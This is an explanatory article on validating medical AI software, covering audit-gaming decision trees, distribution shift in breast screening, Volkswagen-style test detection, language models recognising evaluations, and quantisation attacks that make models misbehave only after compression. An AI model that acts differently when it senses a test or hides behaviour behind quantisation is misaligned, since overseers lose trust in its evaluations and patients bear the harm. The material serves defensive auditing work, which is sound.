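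Their main example is an insurer that saves money by rejecting valid claims. Suppose the auditor's data includes a valid claim for $4,000 from a 52-year-old. The insurer puts this claim in its training data, correctly labelled "pay". It then adds four near-copies labelled "reject": claims for $3,999 and $4,001 from a 52-year-old, and claims for $4,000 from people slightly younger and slightly older. It does the same for every case in the audit, then trains a *decision tree*, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, to fit the data perfectly. The tree then pays only claims that are almost identical to a valid one in the audit.

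The insurer trains the tree in the normal way, so even a proof of correct training would not reveal the trick. The insurer can also include extra copies of the audit cases so that the averages in its training data match the auditor's. A standard statistical comparison would then show nothing unusual.

In experiments on public datasets, a model could score over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh data from the same source, which is worse than chance for a yes-or-no decision. A similar attack produced models that treated men and women almost equally in the audit and very unequally afterwards. The attacks also worked when the supplier knew only part of the audit data. The proof covers decision trees, and the evidence for neural networks, such as the hospital's X-ray model, is still preliminary.

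Luck and colleagues also examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable outright, and three more would be vulnerable if the auditor used public test data, an option their designers had mentioned.

### Why the supplier has to commit first

The remedy is to use test data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The supplier first commits to its model. The auditor then draws fresh cases at random, and the supplier proves how the committed model performs on them. The supplier must commit first because it could otherwise fit the model to the test cases.

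A laboratory that receives the supplier's files can get the same protection by recording the release's digest before it selects the X-rays.

Luck and colleagues also calculate how many cases an auditor needs. Let *t* be the highest acceptable error rate, *n* the number of fresh cases and *δ* a safety margin. The auditor passes the model if its error rate in the test is at most *t* + *δ*. A model with a true error rate above *t* + 2*δ* will then pass with a probability of at most

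2*e*^(−2*nδ*²).

With 10,000 cases and a margin of 2 percentage points, this is about 0.0007. If the highest acceptable error rate is 5%, the laboratory would pass a model that got up to 7% of the cases wrong, and could be confident that its true error rate was no higher than 9%. With 40,000 cases, the 7% and 9% fall to 6% and 7%.

A laboratory needs more X-rays to test a model on a rare condition. If one in a hundred X-rays shows a collapsed lung, a model that never reported one would be right 99% of the time, so the laboratory has to measure missed cases separately. But 10,000 ordinary X-rays would contain only about 100 collapsed lungs, and for 100 cases the formula requires a margin of nearly 20 percentage points. To narrow that margin, the laboratory would have to collect thousands of X-rays of collapsed lungs, probably from many hospitals.

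The laboratory also cannot safely reuse test data that the supplier has seen. This is a weakness in any change control plan that tests every new version on the same images if the supplier has a copy. The laboratory can instead collect new X-rays for each version, or it can keep the images secret, run the tests on its own computers and tell the supplier only the overall result.

### A new scanner or different patients

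The performance of AI software can depend heavily on the equipment used with it. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI product for breast screening, on 55,916 past screenings from north-east Scotland. At the threshold its supplier had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. Mia was still good at ranking women with cancer above those without, but the threshold was far too low for this model of mammography machine. The supplier had never evaluated Mia on that model.

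The supplier then calculated a higher threshold for the site, which exposed another problem. On four of the machines, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped from 8–13% to 24–39%. The jumps happened on different dates, and each coincided with an upgrade to that machine's own software. Nobody had changed Mia, and the recall rate of the first radiologist to read each image stayed roughly the same.

Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0% with separate thresholds for the old and new machine software. Mia flagged 277 of 303 cancers, compared with 261 for the first radiologist.

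Mia's digests would have matched before and after the upgrades. Keeping the original threshold would have meant recalling nearly half the women, so changing the release was right at this site, as long as somebody validated the new thresholds.

A change of patients can have a similar effect. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies, and in all of them the AI did worse on data from outside the original setting, though sometimes only slightly. In the clearest case, a model tested on older trauma patients detected about as many true cases as before, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 30 for every 100 patients without the condition.

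The laboratory's statement should therefore list the scanner models, their software versions and the kinds of patient in the test. Before using the X-ray software, the hospital could run it on a few thousand of its own past X-rays with known diagnoses. Afterwards, the hospital could track the share of X-rays that the software moves up the queue each week. A jump like the one in Scotland would be obvious within weeks, even though the software would still pass a nightly digest check.

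### Software that recognises a test

In the United States, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

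The cars that met the standards in the laboratory had the same software as the cars on the road, so comparing digests would have found a match. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the excess emissions either. Researchers at West Virginia University found them by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving on ordinary roads. In September 2015 EPA announced that it would add screening for software that behaves differently during tests.

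X-ray software could recognise a laboratory from the hospital name or scanner serial number stored in each image file. The laboratory can make this harder by testing with complete, realistic files and checking results from real patients afterwards.

Language models may recognise tests even if nobody has designed them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use, and all did much better than chance. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that a sense of being tested shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but objects that the company does not say how the model's behaviour changed. The effect may be small, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning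 models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

### Testing one format and running another

If the laboratory tests a language model at full precision and the hospital runs a quantised version, the test results may not apply to that version, even if whoever converted the model was honest and followed the standard procedure.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* that someone can prepare weights that behave well at full precision and badly after ordinary quantisation. This works because quantisation rounds the weights, which can make models that behave differently at full precision identical. In one experiment, a model that usually wrote secure code at full precision wrote mostly insecure code once quantised. Testing the full-precision weights more thoroughly would not help much, because the unwanted behaviour appears only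 after quantisation. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the finding to GGUF, the format whose conversions Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild.

Quantisation can also change a model when nobody intends any harm. Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026), in *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights on medical tasks. The 8-bit versions did almost as well as the originals on multiple-choice questions, but some 4-bit versions were clearly worse on at least one task. Llama 3.1 8B's score on open-ended clinical conversations fell by 23%, but this result is less reliable because each model graded its own answers. BioMistral had the largest fall on an exam, 20%, but it had done worse than guessing even before quantisation.

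Their results for Qwen2.5-7B are more worrying. At 4 bits, it lost less than 2% of its score on each multiple-choice test but refused about 18% fewer harmful medical requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) reports the same pattern in 7 of 11 models compressed to 4 bits, with general quality that looked acceptable but refusal rates that fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A quick check that a quantised model still writes good reports would not detect such a change.

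The laboratory should therefore run all its tests, including those for safety, on the exact format that the hospital will use.

### When the validated version becomes unsafe

A release can also become unsafe without changing. Suppose researchers discover that attackers can use a malicious X-ray file to take over any server that uses a certain image-decoding library, and the validated release contains that library. The digests still match every night, and the model is as accurate as before, but the hospital now has good reason to run different software.

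Delaying a security patch can cause harm. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for two months earlier. But a rushed patch can also cause harm, as FDA's software recalls from the 1990s show.

The hospital needs a quick way to approve a new digest, with testing scaled to what the patch could affect. Allowing only the original digest to run would force the hospital to keep the flaw, while accepting anything with the supplier's signature would let in untested changes.

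### Retesting in stages

The laboratory can start by comparing the old and new manifests. If the digests of the weights, tokenizer and thresholds match, the patch has not changed those files, and the laboratory can concentrate on the parts that have changed. It then runs stored X-rays through both versions on the same type of GPU, with the same settings.

| What the patch changes | Test before installation | Result needed |
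|---|---|---|
| Login page or another part that never handles images | A few hundred stored X-rays | Identical scores |
| Image-decoding library | Several thousand, covering every scanner and file type in use | Identical scores |
| GPU driver or serving program | Several thousand, with extra cases near the threshold | The same decisions, with only tiny differences in score |
| Weights, number format or threshold | A full test on fresh X-rays | The performance required for the original approval |

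If a patch fails its test, the laboratory moves to a more demanding test. For example, if a new decoding library changes some scores, radiologists should look at the affected images, and the laboratory may need to repeat the full test. Stored X-rays are suitable for the first three rows because those tests are meant to compare two versions, not to estimate accuracy, but the laboratory should still keep the X-rays secret.

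For an urgent flaw, the laboratory could run the short comparison within a day and sign a statement that expires after, say, two weeks. While the laboratory finished the longer tests, the hospital would install the patch on one of its four servers, then on the rest if nothing went wrong. Until the patch was ready, the hospital could disconnect the servers from the internet and accept images only from its own scanners.

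*Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a similar comparison for larger updates. Researchers used test sets from the British breast screening programme's quality assurance scheme to compare two versions of a commercial AI product with each other and with a large group of trained human readers. The human results give the programme a benchmark independent of the supplier. However, the sets contain a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening, so the programme cannot use them to tell how many healthy women a new version would recall in practice.

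After the patched version passes, the laboratory should remove the old digest from the approved list. Otherwise, a technician who rolled back the software after an unrelated fault would reintroduce the security flaw, and every check would still report a match.
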